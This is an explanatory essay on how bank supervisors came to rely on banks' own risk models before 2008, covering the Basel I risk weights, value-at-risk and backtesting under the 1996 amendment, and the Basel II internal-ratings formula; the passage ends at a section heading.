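# Bank supervisors' reliance on banks' internal risk models before the 2008 crisis

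## Bank capital, risk weights and the supervisor's job

Bank supervisors are the public officials who check that banks can survive their losses. From 1996 they let large banks use their own risk models to calculate much of their required capital, and in 2007 and 2008 several firms that met the resulting requirements failed or needed rescue. Regulators of artificial intelligence now also rely on company figures, including developers' own measures of AI acceleration, the speeding up of AI research by AI systems.

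### Capital, leverage and insolvency

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, mostly loans. If depositors and other lenders supplied $95 of the money and shareholders supplied $5, the bank's capital is $5. The bank has lent out that $5 along with the rest rather than keeping it in a vault.

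Capital divided by total assets is the leverage ratio, here 5%. Bankers often give the inverse, leverage of 20 to 1. Suppose some borrowers default and the assets shrink to $98. The bank still owes $95, so the $2 loss reduces capital to $3, and leverage rises to about 33 to 1. A 2% loss on the assets has cost the owners 40% of their stake. If the assets had shrunk to $94, the bank would have been insolvent, owing more than it owned, and its depositors and lenders would have been $1 short.

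A bank is in trouble well before that point. To get back to a 5% ratio, the bank with $3 of capital must either raise $2 from shareholders who have just lost money or sell $38 of assets and use the proceeds to repay debt, since $3 supports only $60 of assets at 5%. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviewed more than 130 papers and concluded that banks short of capital tend to cut back lending when raising new capital would cost too much.

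Owners nonetheless like to run banks with little capital. If a bank earns $1 a year, that is a 20% return on $5 of capital but only about 10% on $10. Low capital raises owners' returns in good years, while other people bear part of the losses in very bad ones. Those losses fall on taxpayers when the government rescues a bank or repays its depositors, and on the wider economy when one failure spreads to other firms (Weber, 2010, *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*). Insured depositors have little reason to monitor the bank, so the state sets a minimum level of capital.

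### The 1988 Basel Accord

For a long time each country set its own capital rules. In July 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from twelve rich countries that meets in Basel, Switzerland, agreed on a common standard. The Committee published it as *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), which bankers call the Basel Accord or Basel I. The Committee wanted to make banks sounder and to stop banks in lenient countries from undercutting the rest.

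The Accord required banks with large cross-border business to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Half of that had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The other half could include weaker forms of capital, such as debt whose holders had agreed to be repaid after other creditors. One member country pressed for counting only core capital.

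Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets added up after multiplying each by a percentage meant to reflect its risk. The main weights were:

- 0% for cash and for claims on the governments of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies
- 20% for claims on banks in those countries
- 50% for loans against homes
- 100% for loans to private companies

If the $100 bank holds $20 in government bonds, $20 in loans to other OECD banks, $30 in home mortgages and $30 in company loans, its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 4 + 15 + 30, or $49. Its capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, is 5/49, or 10.2%, above the 8% minimum. If the bank swaps its government bonds for company loans, its risk-weighted assets rise to $69 and the ratio drops to 7.2%, below the minimum. The leverage ratio is 5% in both cases.

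Risk weights were attractive because they made capital requirements sensitive to risk. Under a plain leverage ratio, a bank needs as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling factory, so it has a reason to hold the loan instead of the bond. The Committee also thought that risk weights allowed fairer comparisons between countries and covered promises that do not appear on a balance sheet. A guarantee counted at its full amount, while a commitment to lend counted at half if it ran for more than a year and otherwise at zero.

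Under these weights, a bank could report a healthy capital ratio while holding very little capital relative to its total assets. A bank holding only mortgages could satisfy the 8% rule with $4 of capital per $100 of assets, which is leverage of 25 to 1. A bank holding only claims on OECD banks needed $1.60, which is leverage of more than 60 to 1. The Committee conceded that its weights involved "some broad-brush judgements" and warned that capital ratios judged in isolation could mislead. It also built the Accord around credit risk, the risk that a borrower fails to pay, and left most other risks to national supervisors.

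The Accord did well by its own standards. Cornford (2008), in *Basel 2 at a Time of Financial Peril*, counts more than 100 countries that had written it into their rules by the second half of the 1990s. The average capital ratio among major banks in the leading economies rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though the ratio became less meaningful over the same years. Jackson and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise was due to the Accord and how much to investors, who were also pressing banks to raise their ratios.

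### How one weight drove out the safe loans

Every company loan carried the 100% weight and therefore needed $8 of capital per $100, whether the borrower was a blue-chip manufacturer or a firm close to default. Large banks made their own estimates of the capital needed to cover all but the rarest losses on each loan. In *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan (1998) said these estimates ranged from under 1% to well over 30% of the loan amount.

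Two hypothetical $100 loans illustrate the consequences. The safe one earns the bank $0.60 a year after costs and expected losses, and the risky one earns $1.60. The bank's own analysts think the safe loan needs $2 of capital and the risky one $12. Suppose shareholders expect a 15% return on capital.

| | Safe loan | Risky loan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | $0.60 | $1.60 |
| Return on the capital the bank thinks it needs | 30% | 13% |
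| Return on the $8 the Accord required | 7.5% | 20% |

By the bank's own calculation, the safe loan is worth making and the risky one falls just short. The flat 8% capital requirement reverses that ranking.

A bank with $1,000 of company loans, half of them safe and half risky, and $80 of capital has a capital ratio of 8%. By its own estimates it needs $70, so it has $10 to spare. If it sells the $500 of safe loans and lends the proceeds to risky borrowers, its capital ratio is still 8%, because both kinds of loan carry the same risk weight. But by its own estimates it now needs $120, so it is $40 short. Greenspan described this as the extreme case, in which the only assets left on the balance sheet are those that warrant more than 8% capital.

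Practitioners call such manoeuvres regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging assets so that required capital falls without a matching fall in risk. The oldest version is swapping good borrowers for worse ones within a single weight. Securitisation was more powerful. A bank moves loans into a separate legal vehicle, which raises the money by selling bonds to investors. To make the bonds attractive, the bank often promised to absorb the first losses. If a bank sold $100 of good loans this way and promised to cover the first $3 of defaults, it kept nearly all the risk, because good loans rarely lose more than that. Under the American rules that Jackson and colleagues describe, its required capital nonetheless dropped from $8 to $3. If the vehicle made the loans itself and the bank never formally owned them, the same promise counted as an ordinary guarantee and required only 24 cents of capital,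 or 8% of $3.

Banks could also lower their capital requirements by holding credit as trading assets instead of loans. In 1996 the Committee added requirements for trading losses and let banks calculate them from their own value-at-risk figures, which estimate the loss a trading portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. A three-month loan to a first-rate company required 8% capital. Even under the simpler standard method for trading assets, the same company's three-month paper carried a charge of 0.25% for the risk specific to that borrower.

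By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of securitised assets outstanding, excluding mortgages, equal on average to more than a quarter of their loans. Arbitrage was not the only motive, since securitisation also gave banks cheaper and more varied funding. Greenspan defended some of the arbitrage as a safety valve, because without it an excessive capital requirement might have driven banks out of safe lending altogether. The few academic studies of whether the Accord had made banks riskier overall were inconclusive, according to Jackson and colleagues, because nobody could measure bank risk well from the available data.

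The episode did establish a pattern. A University of Oxford (2017) law blog post describes a history of capital rules in which every new rule prompts new ways round it, and those in turn prompt the next rule. Arbitrage was profitable because the official figure differed from the bank's own, so the obvious fix in the late 1990s was to bring the official figure closer to the bank's. In Basel II, the successor accord, the Committee went partway towards this by letting banks estimate their own credit risk.

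### Rule-writers and supervisors

Writing capital rules and supervising banks are separate jobs, often done by different people. The Basel Committee writes standards but has no formal supervisory authority over any bank, and its Accord took effect only as countries adopted it. In the United States, four agencies turned it into binding rules in 1989, according to the archived official page *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*.

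Supervisors apply the capital rule to individual banks. American examiners visited banks, read loan files and graded each bank on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings and access to cash. *Federal Financial Services Regulatory Consolidation* (Eubanks 2005) notes that the law forbade disclosure of the grades outside the bank. Outsiders therefore could not compare the examiners' opinion with the published capital ratio. Supervisors could also ask for more capital than the minimum, and in Britain and the United States they did so bank by bank.

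Large financial groups complicated the job, because one group might own a bank, an insurer and a securities dealer, each with its own regulator. The consolidated supervisor is the authority responsible for the whole group. The table shows the position around 2005. Its American figures come from *Financial Market Regulation* (2007), a report by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

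| Place | Authority | Firms in its charge |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Reserve | 5,154 bank holding companies, including Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America |
| United States | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | 476 owners of savings banks, including the insurer AIG and Washington Mutual |
| United States | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Five investment banks that had opted in: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley |
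| Britain | Financial Services Authority (FSA) | Almost every kind of financial firm |
| European Union | National authorities, such as Germany's BaFin | Each country's own firms, with one consolidated supervisor for each conglomerate from 2005 |

Below the American group supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised nationally chartered banks and the states supervised insurance companies. Both the SEC and the OTS supervised Merrill Lynch, and GAO found that the two had no effective way to settle who was accountable for what. Britain, by contrast, merged nine regulators into the FSA in 1997. The EU had no common supervisor. Jacques de Larosière, a former French central banker who advised the EU on reform after the crisis, still opposed creating one. According to Agence Europe, he argued that the EU had around 8,000 banks, barely 40 of them in multinational groups,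 and that a single office would be too far from most of them.

In March 2007, a year before Bear Stearns collapsed, GAO judged that the three American group supervisors were generally meeting the criteria for comprehensive, consolidated supervision. It mainly criticized their vague objectives and poor coordination.

### Data, skill and standing

However well organised, a supervisor starts out knowing less than the bank, which chose its borrowers, holds their files and sees its positions change by the hour. Christine Cumming (1998), a senior official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubted that anyone except a firm's owners could have the information and precision needed to tailor a capital requirement to that firm. Supervisors can know less in several ways, which call for different remedies.

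A supervisor may lack **data** about what the bank holds and how similar assets have behaved. For example, neither the banks' public accounts nor their reports to regulators contained enough to measure arbitrage in the 1990s, so Federal Reserve staff had to make a rough estimate from the outstanding bonds of ten companies. Their estimate missed private deals and the simple replacement of good borrowers with worse ones. Data shortages are worse for loans than for traded securities, because share prices are public while a bank's history of defaults belongs to the bank.

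A supervisor may lack **skill**, the ability to judge what the data mean. An examiner can have every loan file and the full code of a bank's risk model and still be unable to say whether the model is any good. For instance, a model's accuracy depends heavily on how far borrowers tend to default together, and Cornford points out that such correlations can jump from low to extremely high when markets become volatile. A model that fits calm years may be badly wrong, and spotting this takes people as capable as those who built it. Sometimes the bank's own experts cannot tell either, so the supervisor has no one better informed to ask.

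A supervisor may also lack **standing**, the legal power and recognised authority to make a firm change course. Japan's securities watchdog could investigate misconduct but not penalise it. It had to refer cases upward, and seldom did. American supervisors had formal powers, but a bank could switch supervisors by changing its charter. Eubanks reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US deposit insurer, surveyed 34 banks that had switched to its supervision. Their top reasons included its lower cost, the view that it was "more banker friendly" and the strictness of other regulators. The OTS drew most of its budget from fees on the firms it supervised, so it lost money when a firm left. The SEC had authority over the five investment banks as whole groups only because they had volunteered for it.

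A supervisor without authority will often lack data too, because it cannot insist on receiving them. Even an agency that knows exactly what is wrong with a firm can be unable to do anything about it.

In 1998 Greenspan advised supervisors to use banks' own risk tools wherever practical and to have highly trained staff apply them. He was wary of doing this all at once, and cited two Federal Reserve economists, David Jones and John Mingo, who doubted that the credit models of the day were reliable. The idea was appealing because the banks had both the data and the skill. But borrowing a bank's model does not give a supervisor the means to check it, or more standing when supervisor and bank disagree.

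## 1996: supervisors accept banks' own value-at-risk figures

The Basel Committee first tried to regulate trading without using banks' models. Its 1988 Accord dealt mainly with loans, but by the early 1990s big banks also held large amounts of bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. These can lose value in a day even if every borrower pays on time. The Committee's *Supervisory Treatment of Market Risks* (1993) proposed capital requirements for the risk of such losses, which supervisors call market risk.

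Under the proposal, every bank would use the same method, calculating a charge for each kind of market risk separately and adding the charges together. If a bank stood to lose $10 million from a rise in interest rates and $10 million from a fall in the dollar, it would need capital for a $20 million loss, however rarely the two happened at once.

Banks objected that the formula ignored the most accurate techniques, gave too little credit for diversification and would force them to run two measurement systems side by side, according to the Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995). They wanted to use their own models instead. A senior American bank regulator recalled banks calling the plan "too crude", American Banker's *Basel Committee Drops Formula Approach to Weighing Market Risk* reported when the Committee gave way in April 1995.

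### Why the Committee gave way

Before agreeing to accept banks' own figures, the Committee tested how consistent they were. In the second half of 1994 it gave fifteen large banks an identical portfolio of about 350 positions and asked each to estimate how much the portfolio could lose. The answers varied widely. After the Committee allowed for ambiguous instructions and different ways of handling options, slightly over half of the answers were close together, and the rest were still scattered. Some banks estimated price swings from a few months of history and others from several years. Some added up the risks of different markets, while others assumed that gains in one would partly offset losses in another.

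The Basel Committee found this "sufficiently reassuring" to go ahead. That was generous, because the exercise compared the models with each other and not with later losses, so it showed that banks disagreed but not which of them was right. The Committee responded by prescribing some of the inputs, such as a minimum length of price history, and leaving the rest to the banks.

It also feared that a crude official formula would discourage banks from improving their own risk management, and the test had impressed it with how much money and talent they were putting into their models. According to Weber, Greenspan made a related case to American audiences in 1994, arguing that simple rules could not measure the risk of complex instruments and that more intricate rules would only prompt banks to find ways round them. In 1997 the Group of Thirty, a body of financiers, academics and former officials,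 went further, doubting that supervisors could ever judge a bank's daily figures for exotic derivatives or pay enough to hire people who could.

Regulators rejected an alternative that needed no model, the "precommitment" approach, which Cornford describes. Under this approach, a bank names the most it expects to lose over a set period and holds capital for that amount. If it loses more, it pays a fine or faces a higher capital requirement later. The supervisor only has to check whether losses exceeded the amount. The weakness is that the penalty falls on a bank that has just lost more than it planned for.

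The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), usually called the Market Risk Amendment, let banks choose between a standard method and their own models. Member countries had to apply it by the end of 1997.

### Calculating a value at risk

The models produce a value-at-risk (VaR) figure. If a portfolio has a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

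Historical simulation is one common way of calculating it. The bank takes the portfolio it holds today, works out what that portfolio would have gained or lost on each of a run of past days, and ranks the results. Suppose a bank holds $60 million of shares and $40 million of bonds and looks back over 100 days. These are the four worst:

| Past day | Shares | Bonds | Result for today's portfolio |
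|---|---|---|---|
| Day 17 | −4.0% | +0.5% | −$2.2 million |
| Day 62 | −2.5% | −0.5% | −$1.7 million |
| Day 88 | −2.0% | −0.75% | −$1.5 million |
| Day 35 | −2.0% | +0.25% | −$1.1 million |

The portfolio would have lost more than $1.7 million on only one of the hundred days, so its 99% VaR is $1.7 million. This method needs no theory about how shares and bonds move together, because it uses price changes that actually occurred together on each past day. Other banks assumed a particular statistical distribution of price changes or generated thousands of random scenarios by computer.

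### What the figure leaves out

VaR does not measure how large the worst losses are. If shares had fallen 40% on day 17 instead of 4%, the loss that day would have been $23.8 million, but the VaR would still be $1.7 million. A trader can exploit this with a contract that earns a small fee on 199 days out of 200 and loses $50 million on the other, because the contract by itself has a 99% VaR of zero. Regulators later moved to expected shortfall, which averages the losses beyond the threshold.

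VaR also works badly for assets that are hard to sell. The Committee asked for a ten-day figure because a bank might need two weeks to get out of a losing position. For most instruments, a bank could multiply its one-day VaR by the square root of ten, so a one-day VaR of $1.7 million became a ten-day VaR of $5.4 million. This shortcut is sound if one day's price change is independent of the next. But when everyone wants to sell, prices can fall day after day, and ten losses of $1.7 million in a row come to $17 million. Some assets hardly trade even in good times, so their recorded prices barely move and the model understates their risk. Weber notes that by the mid-2000s, regulators thought ten days was unrealistic for illiquid credit default swaps, contracts whose seller covers the buyer's loss if a named debt defaults.

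Finally, a model built on past prices misses risks that did not occur in the sample period. If days 17 and 62 drop out of the 100-day window and two quiet days replace them, the VaR falls from $1.7 million to $1.1 million, although the portfolio is the same. A long calm period therefore lowers both measured risk and required capital. The Committee required at least one year of price history, or about 250 trading days. With that minimum, a 99% VaR depends on the two or three worst days.

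The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) already listed most of these weaknesses, including that extreme price moves are more common than the usual bell curve implies and that correlations "can change abruptly". The Committee also required banks to run stress tests, which estimate losses in imagined disasters, but the results did not feed into the capital formula.

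### The capital rule and its multiplier

The Committee dealt with the weaknesses by making banks hold a multiple of what their models produced. A bank's requirement for general market movements was the higher of two numbers:

- the previous day's ten-day 99% VaR
- three times the average of that VaR over the past sixty business days

If the VaR of the share-and-bond portfolio had stayed at $5.4 million for sixty days, the bank would have needed about $16 million of capital for a $100 million portfolio. To combine this amount with the requirement for loans, the bank multiplied it by 12.5 and added the result to its risk-weighted assets. Risks specific to one issuer, such as a company's default, carried an additional charge. A bank could model these too, but the charge for them could not fall below half the standard one.

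Banks disliked the multiplier, and some told the Committee that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee kept it at three but gave way on correlations. Its 1995 draft had required banks to add up their VaRs for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, on the cautious assumption that the worst would happen in all four at once. The final rule let banks use the correlations they had observed in the past, provided the supervisor thought their method sound. The Committee hoped this would encourage diversification, but the change also made the capital requirement depend more on relationships that its own paper had called unstable.

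The multiplier of three had no scientific basis when the Committee chose it. Weber calls it largely a political compromise, and the first paper to offer a statistical defence of it appeared in 1997. Still, it was probably the most valuable part of the rule, because it was the only large safeguard that did not depend on the bank's model being right.

The sixty-day average made the capital requirement slow to respond to changes in risk. Suppose a bank's VaR has been $30 million for months, so it needs $90 million of capital, and then markets become more volatile and its VaR doubles to $60 million. The next day the average is $30.5 million and the requirement is $91.5 million. If VaR stays at $60 million, the requirement takes sixty business days, about three months, to reach $180 million. The previous day's VaR sets the requirement only if it is more than three times the average.

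### Backtesting

Supervisors needed some way to tell whether a bank's model was any good. The method they adopted, backtesting, compares each day's VaR with what the bank then made or lost. A day on which the loss exceeds the VaR is an exception. Banks had to count their exceptions every quarter over the latest 250 trading days, and the count set the multiplier. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorted the results into three zones:

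| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

In the yellow zone, the multiplier would normally rise unless the bank could show that its model was sound. In the red zone, the rise was meant to be automatic, and the supervisor could also withdraw permission to use the model.

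This test carried a penalty and used the bank's own profit-and-loss figures, which the bank could not dispute. But 250 days is a short time to judge a claim about losses expected once in a hundred days.

A correct model has a 1% chance of an exception each day. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250−*k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways of picking *k* days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 8.1%, and the chance of four or fewer is 89.2%, so a correct model shows five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time. If a model's VaR is too low, so that losses exceed it on 2% of days, twice the rate the bank claims, the model still has a 43.9% chance of four or fewer exceptions in a year, which puts it in the green zone.

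The Committee published these probabilities itself. Rearranged by zone, they are:

| True exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test reliably detects very inaccurate models but often misses moderately inaccurate ones. How much this matters depends on the distribution of losses. If losses follow a bell curve, a model with a 2% exception rate needs a VaR only about 14% higher to be correct, and the multiplier of three easily covers the gap. If extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies, the shortfall can be much larger.

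With four years of data, a threshold of sixteen exceptions would wrongly flag a correct model about 5% of the time and miss the 2% model only about 15% of the time. But by then the bank would have changed both its portfolio and its model. The Basel Committee accepted that no threshold could keep both kinds of error low. It argued that a limited test was better than leaving everything to a supervisor's judgment, which seems right.

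The calculation also assumes that exceptions occur independently, but in practice they cluster because markets stay turbulent for weeks. The Committee foresaw that a single upheaval, which it called a "regime shift", could produce many exceptions at a sound bank. In such a case, which it said should be extremely rare, a supervisor might only tell the bank to update its model. That was fair to the bank, but it meant that the rule could be most lenient in a crisis.

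The profit figures that banks compared with VaR were also a problem. A trading desk earns fees and commissions as well as gains and losses on its positions, but VaR covers only the positions. If a desk with a VaR of $10 million loses $11 million on its positions but takes in $2 million of fees, it reports a loss of $9 million, which does not count as an exception. The Committee had pointed out this problem and urged banks to develop a cleaner comparison. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks in their American and international sample still validated their models with profits that included fees and the results of trading during the day, which could let a faulty model pass.

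### How the models performed before 2007

Outsiders could not check the models for several years, because banks kept their daily figures private. Jeremy Berkowitz, an academic, and James O'Brien, a Federal Reserve economist, published the first study of these figures. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001, published in a journal in 2002) used the daily profits and VaR figures that six large American banks kept for their supervisors, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000.

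Correct models would have produced about 36 exceptions over the roughly 3,640 daily observations from the six banks, but the banks' models produced 16. At four of the banks, average VaR was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days. The models were very safe by the only test that supervisors formally applied, which was a count of exceptions.

However, 14 of the 16 exceptions fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, nearly collapsed. In those three months the banks had exceptions on 3.6% of days. In the rest of the period they had two exceptions in more than 3,200 observations. One bank's largest one-day loss was about ten times its average VaR for those three months, but it had only three exceptions in the whole sample, which would have put it in the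 green zone. Only one of the six banks had enough exceptions to reach the yellow zone.

Berkowitz and O'Brien then compared the banks' models with a much cruder one, which used only a bank's past daily profits and losses and raised its forecast when recent results had been volatile. The banks' models covered thousands of prices and rates and tens of thousands of positions, but on the whole they forecast no better. For most of the banks that had exceptions in the 1998 turmoil, the simple model's VaR rose by between 80% and 250% from its level in the previous three months, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%. The simple model set lower VaRs on average, yet its total excess losses were about the same size as the banks'.

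Canadian banks were more cautious still. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days of data from the annual reports of the country's six largest commercial banks, covering 1999 to 2005. They found two exceptions, where correct models would have produced 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%, and attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to the banks giving themselves too little credit for diversification when they combined the VaRs of different businesses.

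In *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (2001), Simone Manganelli, an economist at the European Central Bank, suggested that banks overstated their risk, and so held more capital than they needed, because supervisors penalised them for too many exceptions but never for too few. This can only be part of the explanation. The heaviest penalty, a multiplier of four instead of three, raises required capital by a third, and a VaR that is 60% too high raises it by more than that every day. Much of the overstatement was probably accidental. Fee income made reported losses smaller than the losses the models were predicting, and several of the most conservative banks added up the VaRs of separate desks as if all would have their worst day together. The three most conservative American banks also had less modelling experience and generally less sophisticated models.

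A record of almost no exceptions looked to a supervisor in 2005 like proof that banks were being careful. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, later found almost no exceptions at five large American banks in the years before the crisis, with average VaRs roughly twice the actual 1% loss. Supervisors were partly right to be reassured, because banks with inflated VaRs held more capital against trading losses than the rule intended.

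But a margin that comes from fee income or crude addition is unrelated to how well a model copes when markets change. Results from calm years can show only that a model's VaR is high enough for calm years. Models are also easiest to trust in those years, because different risk models give similar readings in quiet markets and diverge sharply in distress, as Zer reports in *Model risk of risk models*. The more important evidence came from the autumn of 1998, when the models performed poorly. From June 2007, the banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied had far too many exceptions, again in clusters.

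### When many banks use similar models

In 2001, while the Basel Committee was drafting Basel II, the economist Jon Danielsson and several co-authors warned that models shared across banks could worsen a crisis, even if each model was reasonable on its own.

Suppose ten banks each hold $10 billion of the same bond, and each limits its VaR on the position to $100 million. Bad news then doubles the size of the bond's price swings. Each bank's VaR rises to $200 million, so each must sell half its holding to meet the limit. One bank could probably find buyers for $5 billion of bonds. But if all ten try to sell a total of $50 billion, the price will fall, because each bank's usual buyers are the other nine, which are also selling. The fall makes the price swings larger, which raises every bank's VaR again and forces more selling.

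Treating market prices as unaffected by banks' own trading is a fair approximation when banks trade for different reasons. It fails when the same signal makes them all sell, because banks that are each acting prudently then together cause the losses they were trying to avoid. A capital rule based on VaR could strengthen the signal, since a rise in VaR increases required capital just as losses are reducing the capital available.

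Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that the banks' VaRs did not move together. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the six American banks' VaRs were as likely to move in opposite directions as in the same one, even in the autumn of 1998. The banks' daily profits were also only weakly correlated, mostly below 0.2, although the correlations roughly doubled over five-day periods. The capital requirement also changed slowly, because the rule used a year of price history and a sixty-day average. Banks' VaRs did rise together in the 2007 crisis, but O'Brien and Szerszen attributed this to a slow adjustment that the banks had in common rather than an immediate shared reaction to the market.

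The evidence covers only six banks and one bad autumn, and the rule let banks use faster-moving figures for their own trading limits. If the official VaR did little to set off panic selling, that was largely because it reacted slowly, which also meant it gave supervisors little warning. A model that responded as quickly as Berkowitz and O'Brien's simple one would have given better warning, but if every bank had used it to set its capital, they would all have come under pressure to sell in the same week.

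## 1999 to 2007: Basel II lets banks estimate their own credit risk

The Market Risk Amendment changed the capital rules only for trading. Loans, the bulk of most banks' assets, still carried the 1988 weights. In September 1998 the Basel Committee announced that it would revise those weights. After three rounds of consultation, it published the new accord, Basel II, in June 2004.

According to Cornford's *Basel II* (2005), the main aim was to bring required capital closer to economic capital, the amount a bank would choose to hold based on its own view of its income and losses. A bank would then gain nothing by selling its safe loans and keeping the risky ones. The Committee also wanted to keep total required capital about the same while giving banks a financial reason to adopt the more advanced methods. It could do both only if requirements rose for banks that did not adopt them.

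Basel II had three parts, called pillars. Pillar 1 kept minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. It covered credit risk, market risk and, for the first time, operational risk, meaning losses from causes such as fraud or failed computer systems. Under Pillar 2, supervisors reviewed each bank as a whole and could ask for more capital where Pillar 1 missed something, such as heavy lending to one industry. Pillar 3 made banks publish more about their risks so that investors could judge them too.

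### What the bank supplies under each option

The credit rules in the Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of the 2004 text on minimum capital, rely on three quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, which usually means falling more than 90 days behind on payments. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower owes at default, which for a credit card can be far more than today's balance. A bank with $100 million of mortgages, a PD of 1% and an LGD of 20% expects to lose $200,000 a year.

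Banks could choose between three options:

| Option | Company loans | Home mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised | The bank estimates nothing. The weight runs from 20% to 150% according to a rating agency's grade, and is 100% for unrated firms | Fixed weight of 35% |
| Foundation | The bank estimates PD. The rules fix the rest, including an LGD of 45% for ordinary unsecured loans | The bank estimates PD, LGD and EAD |
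| Advanced | The bank estimates PD, LGD and EAD and calculates the loan's remaining life | The bank estimates PD, LGD and EAD |

The foundation and advanced options made up the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The foundation option did not cover loans to households, so any bank that used the IRB approach for its mortgages also estimated how much it would lose on each default.

In 1996 the Committee had let banks use their own models to calculate the potential loss on a whole trading portfolio. Basel II gave them less freedom with loans. The bank supplied the inputs, and the Committee's formula turned them into a capital requirement. Even so, *The Sub-prime Crisis* (2008), a paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia's annual conference, says the advanced option "comes close to letting banks set their own Pillar 1 capital".

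### From PD and LGD to a risk weight

For a mortgage, the formula is:

K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD

- K is the required capital as a share of the loan.
- R is the correlation, which measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the state of the economy. For mortgages the Committee fixed it at 0.15.
- G turns a probability into a position on a bell curve, and N turns a position back into a probability.

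The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind the formula. In the model, every borrower has a score for financial health, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A borrower with a probability of default (PD) of 1% defaults if its score falls below −2.33, because 1% of this curve lies below that point. This threshold is the term G(PD) in the formula.

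Each score depends on the borrower's own luck, such as illness or divorce, which is independent of everyone else's, and on the state of the economy, which is the same for all borrowers. The formula assumes an economy so bad that a worse one occurs only once in a thousand years, which is what 99.9% confidence means. Such an economy is 3.09 standard deviations below average. With a correlation of 0.15, it lowers every borrower's score by √0.15 × 3.09, or 1.20.

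In the thousand-year recession, a borrower who could normally absorb 2.33 units of bad luck can absorb only 1.13. Dividing 1.13 by √0.85, the standard deviation of the luck ingredient, gives 1.23. Because 11% of a bell curve lies below −1.23, 11% of these borrowers default instead of the usual 1%.

If the bank loses 20% of each defaulted loan, it loses 2.2% of the portfolio. The formula subtracts the 0.2% that the bank loses in an average year, because the Committee expected banks to cover ordinary losses out of income and reserves. Required capital is therefore 2.0% of the loan. Since capital must be 8% of risk-weighted assets, the formula multiplies this by 12.5 to get a risk weight of 25%.

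| Treatment of a $100 mortgage | Defaults in the extreme year | Capital | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | – | $4.00 | 50% |
| Basel II, standardised | – | $2.80 | 35% |
| IRB, PD 1%, LGD 20% | 11.0% | $2.01 | 25% |
| IRB, PD 0.5%, LGD 20% | 6.7% | $1.25 | 16% |
| IRB, PD 0.5%, LGD 10% | 6.7% | $0.62 | 8% |

The Committee expected to multiply IRB credit risk weights by 1.06, which would raise 25% to about 27%. The bank's own estimates had a much larger effect. A bank that persuaded its supervisor to accept a PD of 0.5% instead of 1%, or five defaults a year among 1,000 borrowers instead of ten, cut its required capital by 38%. A bank holding only such mortgages at the lower PD could have leverage of 80 to 1.

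Company loans used the same formula with two changes. The correlation fell from 0.24 for the safest firms towards 0.12 for the riskiest, because weak firms tend to fail for reasons of their own. Longer loans also needed more capital, since a healthy borrower has more time to deteriorate. In the earlier example, a bank thought its safe loan needed $2 of capital per $100 and its risky loan $12. If the safe borrower has a PD of 0.1% and the risky one 5%, the formula with the foundation option's fixed inputs gives $2.37 and $11.99. The safe loan then returns 25% on required capital and the risky one 13%, so the rule no longer encourages the bank to choose the risky loan. For company lending, Basel II worked as the Committee intended, provided the PDs were right.

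### What the formula takes for granted

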